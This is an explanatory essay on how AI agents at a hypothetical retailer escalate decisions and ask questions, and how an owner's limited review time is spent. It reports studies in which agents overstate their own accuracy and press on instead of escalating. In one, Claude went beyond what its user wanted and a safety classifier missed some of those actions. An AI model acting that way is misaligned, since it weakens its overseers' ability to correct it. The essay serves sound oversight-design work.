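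Agents learn much more about what an owner wants from a careful owner than from a quick one, because mistaken approvals are recorded as what the owner wanted. For the boots returned on day 33, the agents think there is a 50% chance that the owner would rather refuse. A careful owner who wants to refuse still approves by mistake 20% of the time, so after an approval the agents should put the chance that the owner would rather refuse at 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 17%. A quick owner who wants to refuse approves by mistake 93% of the time, so the same chance is 0.93 ÷ 1.93, or 48%. The agents learn almost nothing from the quick owner's approval, but if they turn it into a standing decision, it will govern 40 returns a day.

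In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Repeated approvals may therefore come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

Even when owners take their time over a ruling, it may not reflect their own view. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with an agent that favoured a randomly chosen option, and they went with it 86% of the time. How a case is presented therefore matters as well as how long the owner spends on it, particularly whether it shows the agent's recommendation.

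Since an automatic check caught so much more than people did, the retailer should use one to catch obvious dangers and save the owner's time for questions of intent, which such checks have trouble with. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step back for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

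### Signs that the budget is too large

An organisation could instead set a reliability target for its agents and work out how much review that requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Even the lower share would mean reviewing nearly 3,300 decisions a day for the retailer. The owner could more realistically start from the half hour they have, try 30 cases, and watch for signs that this is too many.

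Mitchell and colleagues suggest several signs that an owner is reviewing decisions less carefully. The owner may spend less time on each case while approving just as many, or take no longer over complicated cases than simple ones. The owner may stop asking for more information when the stakes are high. The owner may also disagree with the agents less often, but this could be because the agents have learned what the owner wants.

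Planting cases with known errors helps show why the owner is disagreeing less. If the owner still catches the planted errors, the agents have probably improved. If not, the budget is probably too large. The planted cases should look ordinary, and nobody should pass the owner's answers on them to the agents as rulings. The owner's confidence is a poor substitute for this test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects, because they had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what was wrong.

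With one planted case a day, an owner who catches 80% of them would catch about 16 in 20 days, and one whose rate had slipped to 50% would catch about 10. It takes longer to find where in the session an owner's attention fades. If the planted case appears at a random position each day, each third of the session will have contained only about 20 planted cases after 60 days. If the owner catches most of the planted cases in the first two thirds but few in the last, a budget of 20 cases a day would be better than 30.

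## When an agent should pass a borderline decision upward

Each decision an agent escalates uses up one of the owner's 30 cases a day, so agents need a rule for when a decision is worth escalating. The standard rule compares the burden of asking with the expected harm from being wrong.

### Deriving the escalation threshold

Suppose a customer-service agent is inclined to pay for the boots that came back on day 33, and estimates a chance p that the owner would agree. If the agent pays, it loses nothing when the owner would have agreed and the full cost of an error when they wouldn't, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × cost of error. If it escalates, the loss is just the cost of asking. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

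- cost of asking < (1 − p) × cost of error, which rearranges to
- p < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of error)

In the earlier example, wrongly paying for a late return cost $10. If a question takes a minute of the owner's time, worth $2.50, an error costs four times as much as a question, and the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. An agent that is 80% sure should pay, at an expected loss of $2, but one that is 70% sure should ask, because paying would lose $3 on average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost if the agent is perfectly calibrated.

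The idea is much older than language models. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) traces it to classifiers with a "reject option", which could decline to answer when their confidence was low. Researchers later developed "learning to defer", in which a program learns its task and, at the same time, which cases to hand to an expert.

Setting both costs takes some thought. Once the owner's 30 places are full, another escalation displaces a case they would otherwise have judged, so it costs whatever their judgment on that case was worth. If the agents send up too much, the owner can raise the price of a question. Raising it from $2.50 to $4 lowers the threshold to 60%.

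The cost of an error depends on how many decisions share it. If the agents have misread the owner's policy on slightly late returns, they get all 40 a day wrong, which costs $400. Asking the owner once costs $2.50 and could settle the policy, so the agents should ask unless they are at least 1 − 2.5/400, or 99.4%, sure. For a one-off refund of the same size, they should act when they are 80% sure. If they are 80% sure about late returns and apply the rule to each return separately, they will pay all 40 and never ask.

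### What other triggers catch and miss

Because agents seldom have a good estimate of p, many designs rely on criteria that are easier to check. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, which draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, sorts decisions by risk, including how hard they are to reverse, and by ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determines the answer. One New Zealand, a telecoms company with more than fifty agents, automates some customer service within set limits, such as never getting a customer's price wrong. People still decide how to balance demand and capacity in its network.

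In *Think Before You Act* (2026), an agent stops and waits for a person if a rule forbids the action outright, the action is irreversible, or the agent can't tell whether the rules permit it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets the confidence threshold according to the stakes, suggesting 90% for a medical agent and 50% for one that summarises content. By the formula above, these figures imply that an error is ten times as bad as a question in medicine and twice as bad in summarising.

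A trigger based on stakes misses small decisions that come up often. If agents escalate only refunds above $500, the owner will never hear about a $64 refund for boots returned late, even though late returns may be costing $400 a day. A trigger based on irreversibility escalates harmless emails because they can't be unsent, and misses reversible decisions that nobody revisits, such as a price cut that would be easy to undo the next day if somebody noticed it.

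Escalating when the instructions are ambiguous works well for gaps in them but fails when an instruction is clear and wrong. Under "No refunds after 30days", an agent would refuse a refund for the boots that sat in a courier's depot and see nothing to escalate. An agent can also escalate the first decision of each new kind, but almost every decision is new in some detail, and this trigger misses cases where the owner has changed their mind about an old kind.

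An organisation also has to decide what happens while a question waits. *Relic* (2026) suggests that agents handle routine, reversible issues themselves, summarise recurring ones periodically, and escalate directly when a decision is irreversible, unresolved or high-impact. It adds that work could stop, slow down or continue in the meantime. The customer-service agent could refund today's boots and ask the owner the general question about late returns, so that the customer doesn't have to wait and the owner can answer in the evening. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists further options, including narrowing what an agent may do. The retailer could let agents pay late refunds of up to $100 until the owner decides, but an agent about to drop a supplier should wait for an answer.

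### How language models choose between acting and escalating

An agent that follows the threshold rule must weigh the two costs as its principal would and know how likely it is to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on both abilities. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether lenders would approve loans, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. In a fifth set of cases, the question was whom a self-driving car should save in an accident.

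After making each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs it also received a hint from a simple statistical model and the hint's accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared hints of different accuracy to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

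The implicit thresholds ranged from about 54% for GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B to above 91% for several others. By the formula, the first two behaved as if an error were about twice as bad as a question, and the others as if it were at least 11 times as bad. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano's threshold was 38 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, so if the retailer switched its agents from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini, the owner could get far fewer escalations with the same instructions.

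To measure calibration, they removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. The method is indirect, because removing the hint might change a model's caution as well as its confidence.

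Overconfidence effectively lowers the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, an agent that overrates its chance of being right by 15 points will act whenever its real chance is above 60%. If that chance is 62% and a mistake costs $10, acting loses $3.80 on average, while asking would have cost $2.50.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct two of the models. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the 75% rule when the models saw the hint, with and without a statement that an error costs four times as much as escalating.

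| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it also reasoned at length. Fine-tuning helped it much more. After training on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint and calculating the expected cost, Qwen made almost every decision correctly, including those about films, which the examples had left out.

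But the trained model still depended on the hint. Without it, the model made up a figure for its own accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and when an error counted four times as much as a question, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned the arithmetic but not how accurate it was. Real agents usually don't get this hint. For example, nobody tells a customer-service agent how often it correctly judges what the owner wants.

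The agents could get the missing figure from the owner's past rulings. If the owner has ruled on 20 randomly chosen goodwill discounts and agreed with 13, the agents can start from 65% instead of guessing. With only 20 rulings, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to questions about what a principal wants, since whether a hotel guest cancels is a fact about a stranger. On the self-driving car dilemmas, which are about values, the models escalated 68% to 100% of the time, and the hint made little difference. That is encouraging, but an agent may treat a decision about a late pair of boots as routine because it doesn't look like a moral dilemma.

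### Tests on newer models

Later tests suggest that more capable models still don't escalate reliably. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight coding models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, repair tasks in which something outside the agent's control had broken. In one, the folder holding the code was read-only, and only someone with more privileges could unlock it. In tasks that needed outside help, the agents had collected enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average, but in 34% of runs they kept going until they hit the 80-step limit.

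When Chen and colleagues added a tool for escalating to a human and instructions on when to use it, that share fell to 6.7%. They added both at once, so it's unclear which mattered more. The effect also varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra escalated in 93.7% of the runs that needed help, while the smaller Qwen3-Coder did so in only 19.7%. In a separate test, a monitor that reminded Qwen3-Coder of the evidence it had already seen raised its escalations from 16.3% to 42.5%.

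Making escalation easier had a small downside. In ten runs, nine of them by Terra, an agent gave up on a task because of a fault that would have cleared if the agent had kept trying. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) found that agents escalated too little even when escalating meant paying for a more powerful research tool instead of disturbing a person. GPT-5.4 gave up on 45 of 115 questions that required the tool and never used it.

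A question of intent is probably harder for an agent to recognise than these impasses. A read-only folder blocks the agent's work, whereas nothing stops an agent from paying for boots that the owner would have refused. The agent can rely only on its own estimate, and newer models still overestimate themselves. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of success before starting command-line tasks, and all were overconfident by 13 to 41 percentage points. Halfway through the long tasks in *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents put their chance of success at 77% on average, but only 31% succeeded. Their average confidence was still 65% by the end.

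These figures make a fixed threshold of 75% hard to use, but an agent's confidence may still be informative. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that confidence helps to rank decisions, even though it isn't a probability until it is recalibrated. A ranking suits an owner who can take a fixed number of escalations. If the limit is 15 a day, the agents can send up the 15 decisions with the lowest confidence among those that matter, without knowing whether a rating of 70% is accurate. But one model should rate all the candidates, because the same number can mean different things from different models.

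### Passing problems up through layers

In a hierarchy, an agent usually asks the agent above it before anyone asks the owner. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) explains why organisations of people work this way. Acquiring knowledge takes effort, and so does finding the person who has it. Production workers therefore learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialised problem solvers, who pass on whatever they can't solve. A few experts can then serve a large workforce because only exceptional problems reach them.

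Much of the retailer's work fits this model. An agent that can't find a missing parcel can ask its manager, which sees every courier's records. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) extends the theory to AI that works alongside people, either doing production work or helping with problems others couldn't solve.

The model fits questions of intent much less well. *The Turing Valley* (2024) points out that knowledge in the standard model is nested, so people higher up can solve everything that people below them can, and more. A managing agent may know more about couriers, but it has no special knowledge of what the owner wants, and it may never have seen the customer's letter. In Garicano's model, a worker who lacks the knowledge to solve a problem passes it on, but an agent can always produce an answer about late boots, and nothing in the answer reveals that the owner would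 disagree.

A question of intent therefore tends to stop at the first agent confident enough to settle it. Suppose the agents' reading of the owner has a 65% chance of being right, and an agent settles the question itself if it estimates that chance at above 75%. If two managing agents make independent estimates, without bias but with a standard deviation of 15 points, each has about a one in four chance of settling the question. Between them, they stop about 44% of questions that should have reached the owner, although neither is overconfident on average.

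In Garicano's hierarchy, the workers at the bottom also handle the most common problems. This is efficient when they can learn the right answers, but when the problems are about what the owner wants, the most valuable questions don't reach the owner.

If the level above can be wrong, Shaikh's threshold becomes the chance that its answer is right minus the cost of asking divided by the cost of a mistake. Suppose a managing agent reads the owner correctly 80% of the time and costs 10 cents to ask. For a single decision where a mistake costs $10, the threshold is 79%, and consulting the manager costs $2.10 on average, including its mistakes, compared with $2.50 for asking the owner. For a policy that covers 40 such returns a day, consulting the manager costs about $80 a day on average, while asking the owner still costs $2.50. An agent that considers one return at a time will ask its manager,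 so the owner will never hear about the policy.

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce design that relies less on an agent's confidence in its own work. The lowest tier that could plausibly do a piece of work attempts it, and an agent one tier up reviews the result. If the work fails review, the first agent tries again with feedback. If the second attempt also fails, the work moves up a tier, ultimately to the principal. The principal always makes certain listed decisions.

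The system spent ten days reproducing a published machine-learning result, with a person checking in once a day. It ran 438 worker sessions and recorded 25 escalations and nine decisions that only the principal could make. It kept the person's answers as standing decisions and read them each time it resumed work. The retailer's owner could easily handle that many questions, but this was a single project with a result that anyone could check. Review one tier up catches work that fails a test, but it would miss a correctly processed refund that the owner would have refused, because that refund passes every test the reviewer knows about.

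### How much arrives after three layers

If each layer passes on 80% of the decisions the owner would want to see, 51% of those made in the bottom layer reach the owner, because each has to get past the agent that made it, that agent's manager and one of the top 5 agents (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Of 125 such decisions a day, the bottom layer fails to raise 25, the middle layer drops 20 and the top layer drops 16, so 64 reach the owner. For decisions made in the middle layer, the share is 64%. The loss is worst at the bottom, where the retailer's agents make nine in ten of their decisions. For 80% of the bottom layer's decisions to reach the owner, each layer would have to pass on 93%.

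The 80% is an assumption, and there is little evidence that it is too low or too high. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports a customer-service agent that detected more than 90% of the conversations it needed to hand over. If each layer passed on 90%, 73% would reach the owner. But that agent was looking for specific kinds of handoff, which is easier than guessing what an owner would like to know. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 reviewed other agents' conversations and recorded far fewer safety events than human raters did. A managing agent with the same weakness would pass on too little.

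Multiplying the three figures also assumes that the layers make unrelated mistakes. If every agent runs on the same model, a manager will probably agree with whatever the agent below thought worth raising, and the share that arrives could be close to 80%. If managers see only summaries, it could be lower than 51%. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), a task that takes three attempts reaches the managing layer only as the final approved output. That saves managers' attention but hides that the task was difficult. Nijkamp and colleagues also compress routine reports, but send escalations up in full because a summary might hide them.

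The alternative is a direct line to the owner, as in AESP. Suppose the bottom layer raises 100 of the 125 decisions worth seeing, along with 400 that aren't. The table compares the direct line with two kinds of managing agent. Discerning managers pass on 80% of the decisions worth seeing and 10% of the rest, while undiscerning managers pass on 10% of everything. The last row assumes that the owner picks all 30 cases at random from the escalations that arrive.

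| | Direct line | Discerning managers | Undiscerning managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations that arrive | 500 | 68 | 5 |
| Worth seeing | 100 | 64 | 1 |
| Worth seeing among those judged | 6 | 28 | 1 |

Managers that can tell which requests matter are worth having, because they save the owner from reading hundreds of trivial ones. If managers can't tell, it is better for agents to send requests directly to the owner, even though the owner will read only a small part of them. Managers are likely to be good at judging questions about missing parcels and much worse at judging questions about what the owner wants. Questions of fact and competence can therefore probably go up through the layers of managers, while questions about the owner's intent should probably go directly to a list for the owner.

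The list would still need sorting. A managing agent could add a recommendation or give a provisional answer so that work can continue, but it shouldn't be able to remove an entry or replace the original question with a summary. Sorting all the questions in one place also makes repeated questions easier to spot. If ten managers each receive four late returns, each may settle its four separately, but a single list makes it obvious that all 40 raise the same question.

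Neither route recovers the 25 decisions that the bottom agents never raised. Some of them may have been close to an agent's threshold, and better calibration would get those escalated. Others won't have seemed doubtful to any agent, so the owner can find them only by looking at decisions that no agent escalated.

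## Asking clarifying questions before and during the work

An agent can ask a clarifying question long before a decision comes up, when a wrong guess has not yet done any harm. But asking involves more choices than escalating, because the agent must decide what to ask and when, as well as whether to ask.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a shop owner tells a purchasing agent to "order more of the brown boots", and the shop stocks two brown pairs. The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the owner means the waterproof pair and a 30% chance that they mean the insulated pair. Ordering the wrong pair costs $100, and a question costs $5 of the owner's time. If the agent orders the waterproof pair without asking, the average loss is $30, so it should ask. If there were only a 3% chance that the owner meant the insulated pair, the average loss would be $3, and the agent should order without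 asking.

The value of information is $30 in the first case and $3 in the second. To calculate it in general, an agent lists the possible answers to a question, works out its best action after each one, and averages the results according to how likely each answer is:

- value of information = average result of the best action after each answer − result of the best action without asking

An answer can change what the agent believes and still be worth little. Suppose the agent asks whether the order is for the spring catalogue. The owner would say yes 80% of the time if they meant the waterproof boots and 40% of the time if they meant the insulated ones. A yes would lower the chance that they meant the insulated boots from 30% to 18%, while a no would raise it to 56% and the agent would order those instead. Asking would reduce the chance of ordering the wrong boots only from 30% to 26%, so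 the answer is worth $4, less than the question costs.

If an answer is sure to settle the matter, this rule gives the same threshold as the escalation rule. It is more useful when an agent can choose among several questions or ask them one after another. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model estimates each part of the formula. It proposes questions, assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, and predicts the user's answers. It then asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the burden of asking, updates its estimates, and stops when no question is worth asking.

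Dong and colleagues compared this rule with several others, including fixed confidence thresholds, under which an agent keeps asking until it is, say, 90% sure. In one test, a correct guess at an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. In one diagnosis, the agent using the 90% threshold stopped after nine questions with the wrong disease, while the agent using the value-of-information rule asked 13 and found the right one. In one animal task, both agents guessed correctly, but the agent using the 90% threshold asked 17 questions and the other stopped much earlier. The 90% threshold was the same for both tasks because it didn't account for how serious a mistake would be.

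The value-of-information rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned the alternatives for each condition. It did worse when the penalty for each question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the highest penalty, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. One likely reason is that the rule picks the question with the highest estimated value, which is often one whose value the model has overestimated. An agent using the rule might therefore ask a busy owner too many questions.

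Low confidence is also a poor guide to when to ask, because an agent may be unsure for reasons that no answer would fix. It may know which boots the owner wants and still struggle to choose among 40 similar suppliers. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* has the agent separately rate its confidence in its action and how incomplete the request is, and ask only when the request seems incomplete. On simulated household tasks, half of them incomplete, this scored 73% higher than using a single confidence rating, on a measure that combines asking needed questions and avoiding needless ones.

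### What tests with incomplete tasks show

Pu, Lee and colleagues (*LHAW*, 2026) made 285 incomplete tasks by deleting details from long tasks in three existing benchmarks. They ran agents on these tasks with and without a tool for asking the user questions. A language model with the full instructions played the user and answered only questions about the deleted details.

One set of 100 tasks required agents to choose and use software tools. With three attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the original versions. It solved 47 of the incomplete versions when it couldn't ask questions and 78 when it could. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 more incomplete versions when they could ask, but GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of attempts and Sonnet in 73%. GPT-5.2 asked about 14 questions for each extra task it solved, and Sonnet about six.

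On 100 code repairs, the model that asked questions more often gained more from asking. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and solved 91 tasks, up from 69 without asking. Sonnet asked in 11% and solved no more than the 79 it had solved without asking. Sonnet had less room to improve, but GPT-5.2 still ended up ahead.

Pu and colleagues rate models by their gain per question, which can mislead because an agent could score well by asking only its best question. On simulated office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question but asked questions in only 18% of attempts, and its success rate rose by 4.8 percentage points. Opus 4.5 asked in 48% of attempts, and its success rate rose by 7.1 points. Under the value-of-information rule, an agent would keep asking until the benefit of the next question no longer outweighed the burden of asking it.

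Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much one more question helps. They told Sonnet that its user was a busy executive, was working but available, or was waiting to answer. With the busy executive, it asked 124 questions over 300 attempts, and the share of required steps it completed rose by 16.7 percentage points. With no information about the user, it asked 186 and gained 23.3 points. With the waiting user, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 124 questions added about 0.13 points each, the next 62 about 0.11, and the last 80 only 0.03. Telling agents that the owner is busy does make them more selective, but in this test it also led Sonnet to skip some questions that were nearly as useful as those it asked.

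When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, but leaving the detail out entirely could prompt them to ask. An owner who writes "offer a reasonable discount" may therefore get fewer questions about discounts than one who doesn't mention them.

Some questions fail because the user can't answer them. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) made 700 incomplete tasks by removing information from real software bug reports, which lowered an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Details of the error, such as the message the program printed, seemed to matter most, and descriptions of what the program should have done seemed to matter less, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish this order.

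They then compared questions that the full report could answer with questions it couldn't. The answerable ones tended to ask for something specific the user could see or do, such as sharing an error message or running a command, while the others tended to ask about the program's inner workings. Asking more questions didn't reliably help, and longer lists had a smaller share of answerable questions.

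The retailer's owner can probably say whether they would take back a particular pair of boots, but not how much profit they would give up for a customer's goodwill. The owner may also not have formed a preference yet. These tests can't show what happens then, because every deleted detail had a definite answer. GPT-5, which played the user in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study, and the simulated user in *LHAW* both worked from complete instructions.

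### Training models to ask

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model to ask better questions by rewarding questions that were specific to the problem, answerable by the user, not already answered in the report, and about the most useful kinds of information. On 250 tasks, an agent solved 22.4% without asking questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's questions and 36.8% with the small model's. The small model's questions led to only three more solved tasks than GPT-5's, but it asked fewer of them (3.0 per task, compared with 5.1).

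Without the reward for answerable questions, the agent's success fell to 24.4%, barely better than not asking. Even with the reward, only about 37% of the model's questions could be answered from the full report but not from the incomplete one. GPT-5's share was about the same. An owner who received such questions would spend much of their time on ones they couldn't answer or had already answered.

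Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models with a method called CIGAsk, which rewards the decision to ask separately from the question itself. The model gains 0.3 points for asking when a query is ambiguous. It loses 0.3 for failing to ask then, or for asking when the query is clear, and gets nothing for correctly staying silent. To score the question, a frozen copy of the model estimates how probable the right answer is with the user's reply and without it:

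- information gain = log(probability with the reply) − log(probability without the reply)

A reply that raises the probability from 20% to 60% gives a gain of log 3, or about 1.1, which the method then scales down. In one example, a user wanted a figure from a financial table that covered two years. An untrained model asked for "more context", got the same request back and gave a wrong answer. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

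Without the reward for when to ask, the model asked about only 17% of ambiguous queries, compared with 87% for the full method. Without the reward for the question, its answers after asking were less accurate. Accuracy also fell sharply when the model in training, rather than the frozen copy, scored the questions.

The trained model still asked about 26% of clear queries. Only about 16% of the queries in the dataset were ambiguous, so roughly 60% of its questions would have been unnecessary. If 1% of the retailer's 11,100 decisions that day needed a question, an agent with these rates would ask roughly 97 of the 111 needed questions and 2,860 unnecessary ones. On one general-knowledge test, the model asked questions on only 5.6% of queries, but that rate would still mean about 600 unnecessary questions a day. When so many instructions are clear, teaching agents not to ask about them matters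 more than getting agents to catch the last few ambiguous cases.

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate the user. A simulated user that is too helpful can distort the training, because a model can then earn rewards with vague questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated customer-service work for a shop. Their simulated user was stricter and revealed details only in reply to a specific, relevant question. Agents that used the model's questions succeeded 3.7% more often, a small improvement that took an average of only 0.3 extra steps.

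### When in a task an answer still helps

An answer loses value as an agent does work that depends on the missing detail. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

- value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work so far that depended on the missing detail)

If an answer about a marketing campaign was worth $30 at the start and 60% of the work so far depended on it, the answer is now worth at most $12. At 90% it would be worth at most $3, which is less than the cost of asking if a question costs $5.

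To measure the decline, Gulati and colleagues took 84 of the incomplete tasks from *LHAW* and gave agents the missing detail at set points in the work, whether or not the agents had asked for it. The experiment covered four models and more than 6,000 runs. The table shows the share of tool-use tasks that an agent solved in at least one of three attempts. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know what to produce, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data or file to use.

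| When the detail arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

In Gulati and colleagues' table, answers about the goal and answers about inputs were both clearly much more useful 10% of the way through the work than at 30%. The table doesn't support their stronger conclusion that an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10%, while an answer about inputs stays useful until about halfway. At 30%, an answer about the goal still brought a quarter of its original benefit, and an answer about inputs brought only about an eighth. Some of the figures come from few tasks, so small differences mean little.

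A late answer can still help. On code repairs, agents that learned of a missing constraint 90% of the way through solved 68% of tasks, compared with 56% if they never learned of it and 81% if they knew at the start. This is probably because an agent can rewrite code before submitting it, but it can't unsend emails to 5,000 customers about the wrong sale.

Agents that chose when to ask questions tended to ask late. In 300 further sessions with a simulated user, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. Their first questions came, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The retailer's agents should therefore settle a job's purpose before they start, when a plan gives the owner a chance to correct them. They can wait a little before asking which price list to use, since they may find the answer by looking.

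### How often agents ask real users

The evidence from real users comes mainly from Anthropic's study of Claude Code. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to Cosmic, a software vendor. As tasks became more complex, Claude's questions increased faster than people's interruptions.

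People seem to step back as tasks get harder. Across other products built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. If people check less, the work depends more on the agent asking about what it doesn't know.

About half the times Claude stopped, it did so to offer the user a choice or clarify a vague request. Users supplied missing technical context or corrected something in 32% of their interruptions, and 17% of the time they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. They changed the requirements in only 5% of interruptions. Claude probably should have asked for some of the missing context.

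Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that a feature for planning work may affect how often it asks. The study measured how often Claude asked, but not how much the answers helped. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. So results can improve while people intervene less, but this doesn't show that fewer questions caused the improvement.

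### Several agents sharing one person

So far, each question has carried a fixed penalty. With 555 agents, the penalty also depends on which other agents are waiting, because answering one delays the rest. Wang and colleagues model several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which may be in the records. In each period, it can search for that information or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question, keep searching or working while it waits, and withdraw the question if a search succeeds. The person is available only in some periods and answers one question at a time. The model assigns penalties to delays, searches, notifications and answers, and the aim is to minimise the total.

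Each failed search makes the next one less promising. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the owner's old emails contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. At some point, asking the owner becomes a better choice for the agent than searching again.

An agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the person is available half the time, there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and one search is enough to find out whether it is. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, and it needs the person 50% of the time. An agent with one more piece of work should ask immediately, do that work if the person answers, and search if they don't. It needs the person 75% of the time. It should ask first because searching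 would delay its other work, whereas waiting for an answer doesn't. A good agent may therefore ask more questions than a worse one.

The obvious way to manage the queue is to give each question a score based on its urgency and how likely the agent is to find the answer itself, and then answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal if it depends only on the task itself. Their example fits the retailer:

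| Agent's question | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the answer is in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing: how deep may tomorrow's discounts be? | 4 | 75% |
| Delivery: which courier should take fragile parcels? | 1 | 10% |
| Marketing: what style of photograph do you want? | 0.5 | 0% |

The owner is always available, and one search finds the answer if it exists. If only pricing and delivery are waiting, the owner should answer pricing first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 rather than 6.14. If marketing is waiting too, the owner should answer delivery first, for 7.36 rather than 7.65. Pricing will then probably find its own answer, and the chance that both remaining agents need the owner is 25%, compared with 90% if the owner answers pricing first. Pricing and delivery are the same in both situations, so a score based on each task alone would get the order wrong in one of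 them. The mistakes are small here, about 1% and 4% of the total cost, so a simple score may still be good enough for many owners.

Wang and colleagues' alternative, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, looks at how much agents delay each other. It works out the lowest expected cost for each task with a person of its own, and then for each pair of tasks sharing one person. The difference is the price of sharing:

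- price of sharing = cost of the pair with one person − cost of each task with its own person

For example, suppose the person is available half the time and two agents can do nothing until they get an answer. The loss per period of delay is 4 for one agent and 1 for the other. The person should answer the more urgent question first, which makes the other agent wait two extra periods on average, so the pair adds a loss of 2. The policy estimates the future loss in any situation by adding up the losses for the single tasks and the added losses for all the pairs. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future loss.

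The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information. When only the person can supply what is missing, its cost is at most twice the optimum. On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07% above the optimum and 18% to 31% below those of three standard rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost when language-model agents carried out purchasing tasks, all of which they completed correctly.

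Those results don't show how well it would work with hundreds of agents. The number of pairs grows quickly, and 40 open questions already make 780. The model also assumes that the chance of finding each answer is known, that every answer is correct, and that one controller directs all the agents. The owner's agents would have to estimate those chances, probably with the same overconfidence they show elsewhere.

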